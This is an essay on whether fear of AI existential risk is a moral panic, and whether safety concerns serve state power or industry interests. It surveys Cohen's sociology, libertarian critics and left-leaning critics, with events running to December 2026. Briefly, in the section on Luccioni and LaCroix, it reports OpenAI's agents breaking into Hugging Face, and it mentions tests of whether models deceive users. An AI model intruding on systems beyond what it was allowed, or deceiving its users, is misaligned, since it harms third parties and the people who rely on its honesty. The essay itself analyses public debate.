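# AI risk as moral panic, and the claim that safety concerns serve state power

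## What a moral panic is, and how the term reached the AI debate

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm about a person, group or thing that people see as a threat to society. Sociologists use the term only when they judge that the alarm exceeds the actual danger. British sociologists began using it in the late 1960s, when they wrote about delinquent teenagers and drug users. Since 2023 critics have applied it to the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

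These critics disagree about who benefits from the fear. Some say politicians and officials stir it up, or at least use it, to expand government power. Others blame the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and argue that describing a product as dangerously powerful helps sell it. Researchers, some of them employed by those companies, dispute both views and say that their warnings are sincere and the danger is real.

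### Mods, rockers and the stages of a panic

The classic account of moral panic is *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), in which the sociologist Stanley Cohen followed the British reaction to disturbances at English seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966. Reporters saw the disturbances as a war between two youth tribes, the scooter-riding mods and the motorcycling rockers. Cohen took his stages from research on floods and tornadoes: a warning, the impact, an "inventory" in which people take stock, and a reaction that covers rescue and repair. Although a flood does not get worse because people react to it, Cohen argued that the reaction to the trouble on one bank holiday helped to produce the trouble on the next.

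The disturbances took place in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast, over Easter 1964. Easter Sunday was the coldest in eighty years, shopkeepers had little trade, and bored teenagers heard rumours that cafés were refusing to serve some of them. Groups scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police arrested 97 people and charged 24 of them, and the local authority put the damage at £513.

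In the next stage, the inventory, every national newspaper except *The Times* gave Clacton a leading report on the Monday, the *Daily Telegraph* under the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Cohen compared the coverage of Clacton and later disturbances with court records, local papers and what he and other witnesses had seen, and found much of it exaggerated. The *Daily Express* wrote of "blood and violence" at Margate and Brighton that Whitsun, but the recorded violence at Margate, though serious, came to little more than two stabbings and a man dropped on to a flower bed. A Brighton paper blamed the youths for a fall of 8,000 in deckchair hire, on a day when the temperature had dropped by 14°F.

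Reporters also predicted that the trouble would return, asking only where, and when a resort stayed quiet they made a story of that too. They turned words and clothes into symbols, until "Clacton" meant mayhem and a fur-collared anorak was enough to provoke hostility. A Dublin paper tied a "Mutilated Mod" to the seaside terror, though the man had been stabbed in a Birmingham park and found dead the day before the disturbances began. Through such coverage, the mods and rockers became folk devils, Cohen's name for the people whom a society casts as the source of the threat.

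The reaction started when people noticed more hooliganism than before and blamed it all on mods and rockers, which Cohen called sensitization. Two days after Margate, 23 boys appeared before West Ham magistrates for pushing and shouting outside a dance hall, and the *Evening News* reported them as a "Mod Crowd". Cohen thought that without the earlier coverage the police might have dismissed the incident as horseplay. Control then spread upwards from local forces to Scotland Yard, the Home Office and Parliament, and RAF planes carried police to the coast. It also grew harsher, because people who believed the menace was vicious and spreading had good reason to want harsh measures.

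The alarm also spread to the beatniks who slept on the beach at Brighton. A few weeks before Clacton, the town's chief constable had said they were no nuisance at all. Afterwards, councillors suggested hosing them off the beach, and a local MP wanted a total ban on beach sleeping. Sociologists call such campaigners moral entrepreneurs, meaning people who press society to recognise something as a threat and act on it.

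Cohen used a model by the criminologist Leslie Wilkins to explain how the reaction to trouble could cause more of it. In this model, punishment isolates a group, its members come to see themselves as outsiders and behave accordingly, and that brings more punishment. Thirty years later Cohen called this the weakest link in his book, because it rested on a thin idea of how media coverage changes behaviour. His findings on exaggeration are much better supported, since he could compare the headlines with the charge sheets.

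### Five criteria

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in *Moral Panics* (1994), turned this kind of story into a checklist. An episode has to show all of the following:

- Concern: people worry, measurably, about the supposed threat.
- Hostility: they feel moral outrage at those they hold responsible.
- Consensus: a large part of society, though not necessarily all of it, agrees that the threat is serious and that somebody must act.
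- Disproportion: the alarm goes beyond the danger. Without this gap there is concern but no panic.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and dies down again.

Disproportion has drawn the most criticism, because calling a reaction excessive requires measuring the danger, and sociologists have no special authority to do that. Cohen replied in the introduction to his third edition that a rough count is enough in many cases. If about 200 people a year make fake asylum claims, a politician who says they are flooding the country is exaggerating. Cohen conceded that no count settles what an event symbolises. He also thought that forecasts are open to scrutiny, but the test is harder to apply to an alarm about something that has not happened yet, because there are no past cases to count.

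Two further points in Cohen's introduction are often overlooked. Calling something a moral panic does not imply that its object is imaginary. At Clacton, for example, windows really were broken. A scare about a hazard is also not automatically a moral panic. Cohen did not count the British alarm over BSE ("mad cow disease") as one, because people treated it mainly as a technical matter. It would have become one if the public had come to see taking the risk as a moral offence.

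### Technopanic and securitization

A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology. The media scholar Alice Marwick used the word in 2008 for the American scare about sexual predators on MySpace, an early social network, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer later extended it to fears about information technology in general. A technopanic differs from other moral panics only in its folk devil, which is a device, its makers or its users, whereas Cohen's was a type of teenager. It is still disproportionate by definition, so anyone who calls the fear of AI a technopanic is claiming that the fear is excessive and needs to support that claim.

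Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a different concept, securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), a founding text of the Copenhagen School of international relations. Someone with standing, often a head of government, declares that something people value faces a threat to its survival, and on that ground asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue is securitized; otherwise, the speaker has only attempted to securitize it. The term applies whether or not the threat is real. A government that suspends elections because an enemy army has crossed the border has securitized a real danger, and the public's alarm would not be a moral panic. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde still generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, because emergency treatment cuts debate short even when the emergency is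 real.

### Invention, exploitation and drift

The charge that AI alarm serves power comes in three versions, which need different evidence.

Invention is the claim that people made up the fear to gain power. To prove it, a critic would have to show that those who spread the warnings did not believe them, or knew they were groundless, and spread them to gain power. Private messages that contradict public statements would count as evidence. Showing that they benefit from the fear would not be enough, because people can also benefit from fear of a real danger, as a fire chief does from fear of fire. Although Cohen wrote of "manufactured news", he found little outright invention. Some of the interviews with young hooligans struck him as absurd, but he thought reporters had mostly distorted them to fit their idea of how a hooligan should talk, without necessarily faking them.

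The exploitation claim is that somebody uses a fear people really feel, justified or not, to gain power. To support it, the critic must show that the powers would do little against the stated danger, or that the same person already wanted them for other reasons. Cohen found people in Devon and Cornwall, far from any of the fighting, citing the mods and rockers to justify new measures against beatniks.

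Drift requires no bad intent. Each official reasonably responds to the fear by doing a little more than before, and power grows as a result. The critic has to show that powers spread to other uses or outlasted the danger, and explain how this happened. Brighton's police mostly resisted pressure to clear out the beatniks, but by August 1965, under a new policy on parental responsibility, they were rounding up 15-year-old girls who slept on the beach.

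A warning can be sincere unless the person giving it invented the danger. People can exploit a real danger, so proving that AI is dangerous would not settle whether those asking for new powers are exploiting it, or vice versa. This also applies when a company benefits rather than a state.

### From the 2023 letters to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, more than 30,000 people signed it, and researchers who work on AI's present harms objected that it dwelt on speculative risks. The letter also called for the use of state power, with governments imposing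 a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted that passage in a draft Senate bill.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The next month the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the alarm a moral panic and warned that people were already using it to demand new restrictions.

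The dispute intensified again on 3 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human abilities and to pause other advanced AI work until a federal regulator has set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

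Within days Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", which is a charge of wrongdoing as well as an estimate of risk. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. An essay in Prospect, a British magazine, described the response as a "panic" and complained that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from. The essay argued that the public had fixed on the wrong danger, and listed lost jobs, disinformation and the industry's political weight among the real ones.

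On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a call for outside oversight of AI development. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and that on 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

By November the sociological term had a full academic treatment. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) apply Cohen's model to AI and call the result inverted, because the alarm comes largely from the executives who sell the product and the folk devil is an imagined machine rather than a marginal group. They object that the word "AI" lumps unlike things together, but their own phrase "moral panic about AI" does the same to some extent, since it covers both the fear of extinction and protests against data centres,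 whose demands on local power and water are not speculative.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, leaders of three frontier AI developers backed new controls on AI within hours of one another. Amodei published the second part of his essay, which proposed, among other things, letting government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on AI capabilities, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated firms instead of the public.

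Two days later, on 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Reports differed on what lay behind the speech. Common Dreams, in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), wrote that Amodei had announced a halt to the development of Anthropic's most advanced models, whereas VandeHei and Allen describe a later release schedule and a six-week delay in training the next one. Sanders granted that AI might turn out well without new laws, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry," as quoted in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. Cohen noted in 1972 that people use almost the same phrase both in moral panics and when a physical threat is at hand, so the phrase does not help distinguish the two. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January.

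## The case that AI safety is a pretext for state control

Most of the writers who say that fear of AI enlarges the state are libertarians or conservatives. They disagree about a good deal, including whether anybody intends the result, but they draw on the same argument:

1. Fear makes people accept powers that they would normally refuse.
2. The danger from AI is speculative.
3. The remedies on offer are licences for building AI, inspection of the builders, and international control.
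4. Such powers outlast the occasion for them.
5. People should therefore resist the fear.

The charges of invention, exploitation and drift depend on different premises. A critic who alleges invention must establish the first three and show that the people spreading the warnings know the second is true. The critic doesn't need the fourth, because even temporary power is worth having. A critic who alleges exploitation needs only the first and third premises and evidence of an ulterior motive. One who alleges drift needs the first, third and fourth.

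Proving one of these charges would not show that AI safety is a pretext for state control. If AI might kill everyone, people would be right to be afraid, and the tendency of emergency powers to last would be a reason to write expiry dates into them. Most of these writers therefore rely on the claim that the danger is speculative. Jeremy Howard, whose essay is discussed below, tries to make the case without that claim.

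### From frightening essays to bills

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) give the fullest account of how fear of AI might lead to new laws in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, written for the Abundance Institute, a Salt Lake City think tank that wants fewer obstacles to new technology. They accept that algorithms "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue calmly. They object to campaigners who set out to terrify the public and politicians. They use "technopanic" more loosely than most, for any intense response to a new technology, justified or not.

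In their account, the fear starts with essays such as the one Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote for *Time* in March 2023. He wanted governments to track every graphics chip sold and to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Editors found that such pieces drew readers, the public grew more worried, and politicians responded. American states had taken up more than 90 AI bills by the summer of 2023. By April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress.

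Some of these links are weak. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite Monmouth University polls in which the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the human race rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 56 per cent in 2023. But Monmouth published the second poll in February 2023, before Yudkowsky's essay and both open letters appeared, so the essay and letters cannot have caused the rise. The totals also do not separate bills about extinction from other bills. The politicians' motives described in the report are mostly ordinary. Italy banned ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licences for generative AI while talking about privacy, children and foreign adversaries. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues themselves write that most governments had not acted on the more radical calls.

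The best example for this view is Ian Hogarth, a British investor. In April 2023 he proposed in the *Financial Times* that governments confine the most ambitious AI research to a secure "island" and outlaw it everywhere else. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce. But Britain did not adopt his plan, and the taskforce became an institute that tested models by agreement with their makers.

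The report is stronger on the remedies themselves. It lists proposals to put tracking devices in chips, make cloud companies report their customers, cap computing power, and nationalise the leading laboratories. The most extreme example is a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras that would let the authorities monitor everyone in real time, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in a 2019 talk. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that most people who worry about extinction do not go that far. The objection that they picked out the wildest ideas is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Sanders wants to ban superhuman AI outright and Amodei, who runs a frontier developer, would let government block training or releases.

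The report blames companies that sell their products by calling them dangerous, donors who fund research on extinction, and journalists who want readers. It does not allege a plan by the state. A year earlier, in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, an article for the blog Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt had come closer to alleging that the threat was invented. She defined a "doomer" partly as someone who makes up scenarios of human extinction, and accused some campaigners of making a living from the panic.

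The version of the argument that says the danger was invented is weakest in its claim that the people giving the warnings do not believe them. One of Weiss-Blatt's own examples counts against this claim. She quotes Sam Altman saying in 2016 that his friends talked about the end of the world when they got drunk, and that he tried not to think about it too much but kept guns, gold, antibiotics and Israeli gas masks. She presents this as a sign that he likes to frighten people, but he said it six years before he had ChatGPT to market, and keeping those supplies suggests that he thought the danger was real.

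### What if the danger is real?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023. The essay began as a hostile review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority to enforce them, possibly through licences. Many of its authors were connected to OpenAI or Google. Howard (2023) argues that if AI stops improving well short of superintelligence, licensing would be unnecessary and would protect some firms from competition, which he thinks would be a shame but bearable. He thinks licensing would do more damage if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

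He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The staff of a few licensed companies keep the full version and can use it to build better models faster than outsiders can, so their lead grows until they may be more powerful than any state. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to steal the model, bribe somebody for it, or train their own, which cost about $100 million at the time.

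To prevent that, governments would have to monitor the hardware. Howard cites Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who had studied how to use chips to detect large training runs. Shavit thought that policing people's personal computers would be ethically unacceptable. Howard replies that the controls would fail without such policing, because volunteers could link their gaming machines over the internet and train a model together. He calls the result a "Dislightenment", a retreat from the Enlightenment's trust in ordinary people to an older reliance on the powerful for safety.

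In this drift argument, everyone may be sincere, and the people who end up with too much power are as likely to be company staff as officials. Howard does also warn that a licensing board could become the most powerful body in the world. He had made a similar point with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). According to its subtitle, the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. The free-market economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the summary of Howard's own essay and called its contents "basic truths".

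Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. People would be liable for any harm they did with a model. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and in some cases pass a safety audit first. Governments would secure dangerous equipment, such as DNA printers, rather than every computer. He would also let people publish powerful models openly, so that defenders had the same tools as attackers.

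Howard's essay claims that controls would concentrate power disastrously, but also that they would not work because models are so easy to copy. These claims weaken each other. Among those he expects to get hold of the models are organised criminals, governments and anyone who can find a leaked copy online. They are a worrying group, but not a small elite. He also argues that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers run their models, test them and connect them to other systems before release, and a rule that began only at release would miss any harm this caused.

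His argument also still depends on how likely the danger is. He favours waiting partly because "we have time", a claim he bases on a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. If that figure is much too low, waiting is riskier than he allows. Publishing a powerful model is also at least as hard to reverse as licensing one, since nobody can recall the copies.

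Drift depends most on the premise that powers outlast their occasion, and Howard supports that premise poorly. To show that bad rules can take decades to undo, he borrows a comparison with leaded petrol, which stayed on sale long after its inventor had suffered lead poisoning. But leaded petrol was a profitable product, and legislation eventually pushed companies towards safer alternatives, so the example shows that a lack of regulation can persist. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which ended after a month, is a small case of a regulator using a power and then backing down. The Patriot Act, which Weiss-Blatt and colleagues mention, is a more promising comparison for his side.

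### Baptists, bootleggers and a meeting in Washington

Andreessen's June 2023 essay clearly states the exploitation version. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Andreessen writes that a moral panic takes "what may be a legitimate concern" and inflates it into hysteria (quoted on Wladawsky-Berger's technology blog, 2023), so he does not claim that the fear is baseless.

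Marc Andreessen based his account of who benefits on Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on principle and bootleggers grew rich from the ban. In his version, the Baptists of AI spread the panic and the bootleggers take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His bootleggers were mainly company executives who would gain from rules that kept out competitors, so the charge is more one of regulatory capture than of state ambition. Separately, he worried about control over opinion, and thought that attempts to align AI with "human values" would let a "thought police" decide what the machines may say (Fortune, 2023).

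Andreessen also asked people who predict catastrophe what their testable hypothesis was and what would prove it wrong. He complained that they mostly replied that nobody could prove catastrophe would not happen. He was right to reject that reply, but his questions show only that the danger is unproven, not that it is unlikely. Researchers cannot test human extinction directly, but they can test whether models deceive their users or help people make weapons, and those results bear on how likely extinction is.

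In December 2024, on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly*, Andreessen gave an account that, if accurate, would be direct evidence that officials wanted control. He said that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had met members of the Biden administration in Washington that May. According to him, the officials told them not to bother funding AI start-ups, because two or three large companies would run the field under close government direction. When he objected that universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind AI, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again. He said the meetings persuaded him to endorse Donald Trump.

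Andreessen did not name the officials in that interview. He invests in AI start-ups and told the story after backing the administration's opponent, so he had reasons to interpret whatever the officials said in the worst way. The administration's published policy was also much milder than he described. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest models but did not require a licence. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, an agency of the Commerce Department advised against restricting models that anyone can download for the time being and recommended monitoring them instead.

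None of that settles what someone said in private, perhaps about plans for a second term. If Andreessen's memory is accurate, at least some officials were considering a very large extension of state power. His account would still not show that they had invented the danger, since he does not describe them as doubting it. To show that they were exploiting it, he would also need evidence that they wanted a few obedient companies for some reason other than safety. The remark about physics suggests the opposite, since the government classified that research because of a weapon that worked.

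### Thiel's world state

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, went further in interviews and lectures in 2024 and 2025, arguing that because nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could each end civilisation, frightened people will look for an authority that can stop dangerous research. That authority would have to be global, because research stopped in one country would move to another. He argued that a world state with the power to stop any laboratory would be a tyranny no one could escape. Thiel, who is a Christian, identifies its ruler with the Antichrist of the New Testament. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that such a figure would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon.

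Thiel takes the dangers of both AI and a world state seriously and says he is looking for a way between them. His argument depends on the claim that international control would lead to a world state, not on the AI danger being speculative or anyone lying about it. The history of nuclear weapons offers a test of that claim. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that life on earth might end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and the world survived. They take this to show that voluntary arrangements were enough, but nuclear control has never been merely voluntary. Since 1970 a treaty has obliged most countries to admit inspectors and account for their nuclear material, and this has not produced a world state.

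Thiel could answer that uranium is much easier to watch than software. Howard's point about home computers matters here, because if a dangerous model needs an enormous data centre, inspectors can visit the site as they visit an enrichment plant, but if it runs on ordinary machines, they would have to look inside people's houses. The amount of surveillance needed to control AI therefore depends on how much computing power dangerous systems need, which may fall over time.

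A world state is also a speculative danger. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues tell policymakers to act on actual harms and disregard hypothetical ones, yet they quote another writer to warn that global totalitarianism is "its own existential risk". A libertarian can reply that totalitarian governments have already killed millions, while no superintelligence has killed anybody. That is a fair point about national governments, but a tyranny covering the whole world has never existed. Critics who warn of one are therefore reasoning about an event without precedent, which they object to when other people do it about AI.

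Douthat also objected that Thiel himself has invested heavily in AI, and that Palantir sells governments tools for analysing data about people, which a world ruler would presumably find useful. Thiel said he did not think he was helping to bring such a ruler to power.

### September 2026

After Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for outside oversight, three new versions of the argument appeared within five days. Staff at the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against internet censorship, came closest to alleging a plan. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), they describe a cycle in which AI companies commission safety evaluations, the evaluators publicise alarming incidents, wealthy donors pay for journalists to cover them, and public fear then increases demand for more powerful evaluators and regulators. They compare the people involved to the researchers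 who, in their view, censored social media in the name of fighting disinformation.

Their main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning Donald Trump or simply restoring his account. These included delaying his posts for seven days and making readers watch instructional material and answer questions before they could see posts that broke the rules. Two years later OpenAI appointed Ovadya to a committee advising on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI, including how chatbots should discuss public figures.

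Someone who disliked his ideas for Facebook has reason to watch what he recommends for chatbots. The OpenAI programme was about what chatbots should say, and it would have made just as much sense if nobody had ever worried about extinction. The example supports a concern about censorship but doesn't connect it to the fear that is supposed to be the pretext. The Foundation for Freedom Online also attacks METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, because its chief executive has argued for open borders and because it works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact shows whether METR's tests are accurate. The cycle the foundation describes could also occur without a plan, if everyone involved believed the danger was real.

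Matthew Petti thinks the concern is sincere. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason on 22 September, he argues that many AI researchers and their fiercest critics share an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon replace humanity, and that this belief leads them to want AI kept in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He argues that a ban on independent research would leave the public unable to understand the technology or defend itself against those who misuse it. If Petti is right about the motive, the foundation is wrong to suggest that concern for safety is only a cover.

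Petti's main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known writers on AI safety. In the happier ending, the US government forces the AI laboratories to combine under the president's control and pressures China into an agreement on advanced computers, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Petti reasonably finds this dystopian. But *AI 2027* presents the ending as a guess at how events might go well, and states that it does not endorse many of the choices in it. The scenario therefore shows what some people in the field can imagine accepting, but not that they want it.

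*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a related complaint. It expresses respect for people who honestly fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI, which is a mild form of exploitation. Campaigners for all sorts of causes test their messages, including those who believe every word, so the surveys alone do not show what motivates these organisations.

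Michael Lind, a political writer, makes the most modest case of the three in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind 2026), published in the online magazine UnHerd. He argues that existing law, with some changes, can deal with any threats from AI. He rejects both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new regime because he says they treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence. He is especially struck that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, seem to agree with him. On 19 September, at the height of the alarm, Trump wrote that the government could find the "BAD" in AI with existing criminal and civil courts. This counts against the first premise, since a frightened public had not pushed this president into claiming new powers over AI companies.

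Khan wrote that discussion of new legal regimes should not distract from enforcing the laws that already apply to dangerous products, and that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside them. This is not quite the position Lind attributes to her, because someone could agree with Khan and still support a licence for frontier models.

Relying on existing law avoids most of the dangers the other writers describe, because it creates no licensing board or world authority. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and the threat of damages only deters a company that could be made to pay them. This approach works for a faulty medical device or a fraudulent chatbot. It would do much less about an accident big enough to bankrupt the developer, and nothing about one that made lawsuits impossible.

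## The case that industry produces the panic and gains from it

A second group of critics also thinks the fear of extinction is overblown, but blames the companies that build AI. Most of them are academics and campaigners on the left, and many had spent years documenting harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the copying of artists' work. They argue that the warnings bring the companies money and deference, while the harm already under way gets too little attention.

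The most systematic version of this case comes from Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental costs of AI, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University. They start with the word "AI".

### One word for many machines

The mathematician John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, partly to win funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and partly to set their work apart from cybernetics, a neighbouring field. People now use it for methods of computing, particular models, consumer apps, networks of data centres and superintelligent machines that nobody has built. Speakers switch between these meanings without saying so, and there is no agreed test for what counts as AI. Luccioni and LaCroix add that the things called AI may have nothing in common except the name. This would still be true even if everybody adopted the same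 definition.

Their clearest example is about the climate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would use far more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs that help model the climate or search for new materials are mostly small and predictive. The large language models behind the data-centre boom need vastly more energy and have shown little benefit for the climate. Because both are called AI, executives can use the promise of the small programs to excuse the energy the large ones use.

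The word has a similar effect in discussions of danger. At demonstrations against AI, some placards show killer robots and others give figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix think such protests help to make a jumble of products seem like a single being with a will of its own, which is how the companies like to present it. Such a being is also convenient to blame. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and much of the discussion was about "rogue" AI. Luccioni and LaCroix would have treated the episode as a company's security failure, subject to ordinary negligence and cybersecurity law.

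The example is fair, but OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in doesn't remove the need to understand why its agents did it. Luccioni and LaCroix also go too far in concluding that any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail. The European Union's AI Act defines the term broadly and attaches different duties to different uses. Sanders's bill covers machines that surpass human abilities, a category that is hard to define but excludes hiring software.

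### A panic led by executives

In classical moral panics, the people raising the alarm want less of the thing they fear. The executives who warn about AI ask for enormous amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore call the panic inverted. They argue that the warnings advertise the product, since only a very powerful machine could destroy civilisation. In their view, alarm and hype support each other, because the prospect of catastrophe justifies spending on safer systems and the promise of great benefits justifies leaving that spending to the companies.

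This argument better explains why a company might welcome the alarm than where the alarm came from. As Prospect points out, Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence appeared in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking also warned repeatedly. Executives later made the alarm much louder, but they did not start it. Luccioni and LaCroix cite no figures showing that the warnings increased investment. Investors also had another obvious reason to put in money, since hundreds of millions of people had begun using chatbots.

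### Mugging and the British state

To explain the politics of the alarm, Luccioni and LaCroix turn to *Policing the Crisis* (Hall, Critcher and colleagues, 1978). Stuart Hall and his colleagues at the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies in Birmingham wanted to know why Britain became so frightened of "mugging" in the early 1970s. In August 1972 somebody stabbed an elderly man to death near Waterloo station in London, and the press reported the killing as "a mugging gone wrong". The word was American, and newspapers presented the crime as a new import too. Judges began to pass exemplary sentences. In March 1973 one gave a 16-year-old in Birmingham twenty years' detention for a violent robbery that yielded 30 pence, some keys and five cigarettes.

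"Mugging" was a new name for street robbery, an old crime that was growing more slowly than in earlier decades, according to Sociology Twynham's *Stuart Hall Policing the Crisis* (2014), a summary for students. Special police squads helped to produce the statistics, because officers who go looking for muggers make more arrests, and the arrests then seem to justify the squads. Reporters took most of what they wrote from police officers, judges and ministers, whom Hall and colleagues called "primary definers" because they settled what the story was about before anyone else could comment. Hall and colleagues' figures are stronger evidence that the crime was old than that the public had no reason to worry, since robbery was still increasing.

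Most of the book is about why the alarm came when it did. Hall and colleagues drew on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, in which a ruling class governs mainly by consent and keeps force in reserve. According to Protean's *Policing the New Crisis* (2024), they saw the upheavals of the 1970s as part of a longer decline. After the war, business and labour had reached a compromise that paid for the welfare state and brought prosperity. By the end of the 1960s the economy was stagnating and the compromise was breaking down. As the state lost consent, it relied more on police and courts. The mugger, whom the press and public imagined as a young black man, became a focus for people's unease and a reason to accept harsher government.

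Margaret Thatcher won power on a promise of law and order the year after *Policing the Crisis* appeared. Clarke, who co-wrote the book, looked back on it thirty years later in *Still Policing the Crisis?* and found it rather depressing how much they had got right.

Luccioni and LaCroix apply this to AI by replacing the mugger with the imagined machine. People have concrete grievances about strained power grids, water, working conditions, surveillance and stolen data. If the public argues about whether a future system will escape control, those grievances look like side issues, and the main question becomes a technical one for the companies' engineers. They call this "symptomatic reductionism", or treating the most visible sign of a problem as the problem itself.

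The comparison is loose in one important respect, because the 1970s panic was about actual young men, whom police stopped and courts imprisoned, and a superintelligence can't be arrested. The officials who defined mugging as a crisis also belonged to the state that gained power as a result, so *Policing the Crisis* is closer to the libertarian charge here than Luccioni and LaCroix's use of it suggests. The idea of primary definers applies to AI much better. Prospect quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that journalists listen in wonder to people from the industry, whether boosters or doomers, and put its critics in a "sceptics box".

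### The tobacco comparison

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Berlin, compares AI companies with older industries. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research, which delayed regulation for decades. Kayser-Bril writes that Meta and YouTube still argue this way when people accuse them in court of designing addictive products. He considers it new for companies to volunteer, as AI companies do, that their product might end civilisation. Even the nuclear industry, which has had real catastrophes, has always played down the danger.

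Kayser-Bril explains the difference by timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation in mind. Then the two open letters about loss of control and extinction appeared. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and moments later praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone arranged this in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, so he is accusing them of exploitation.

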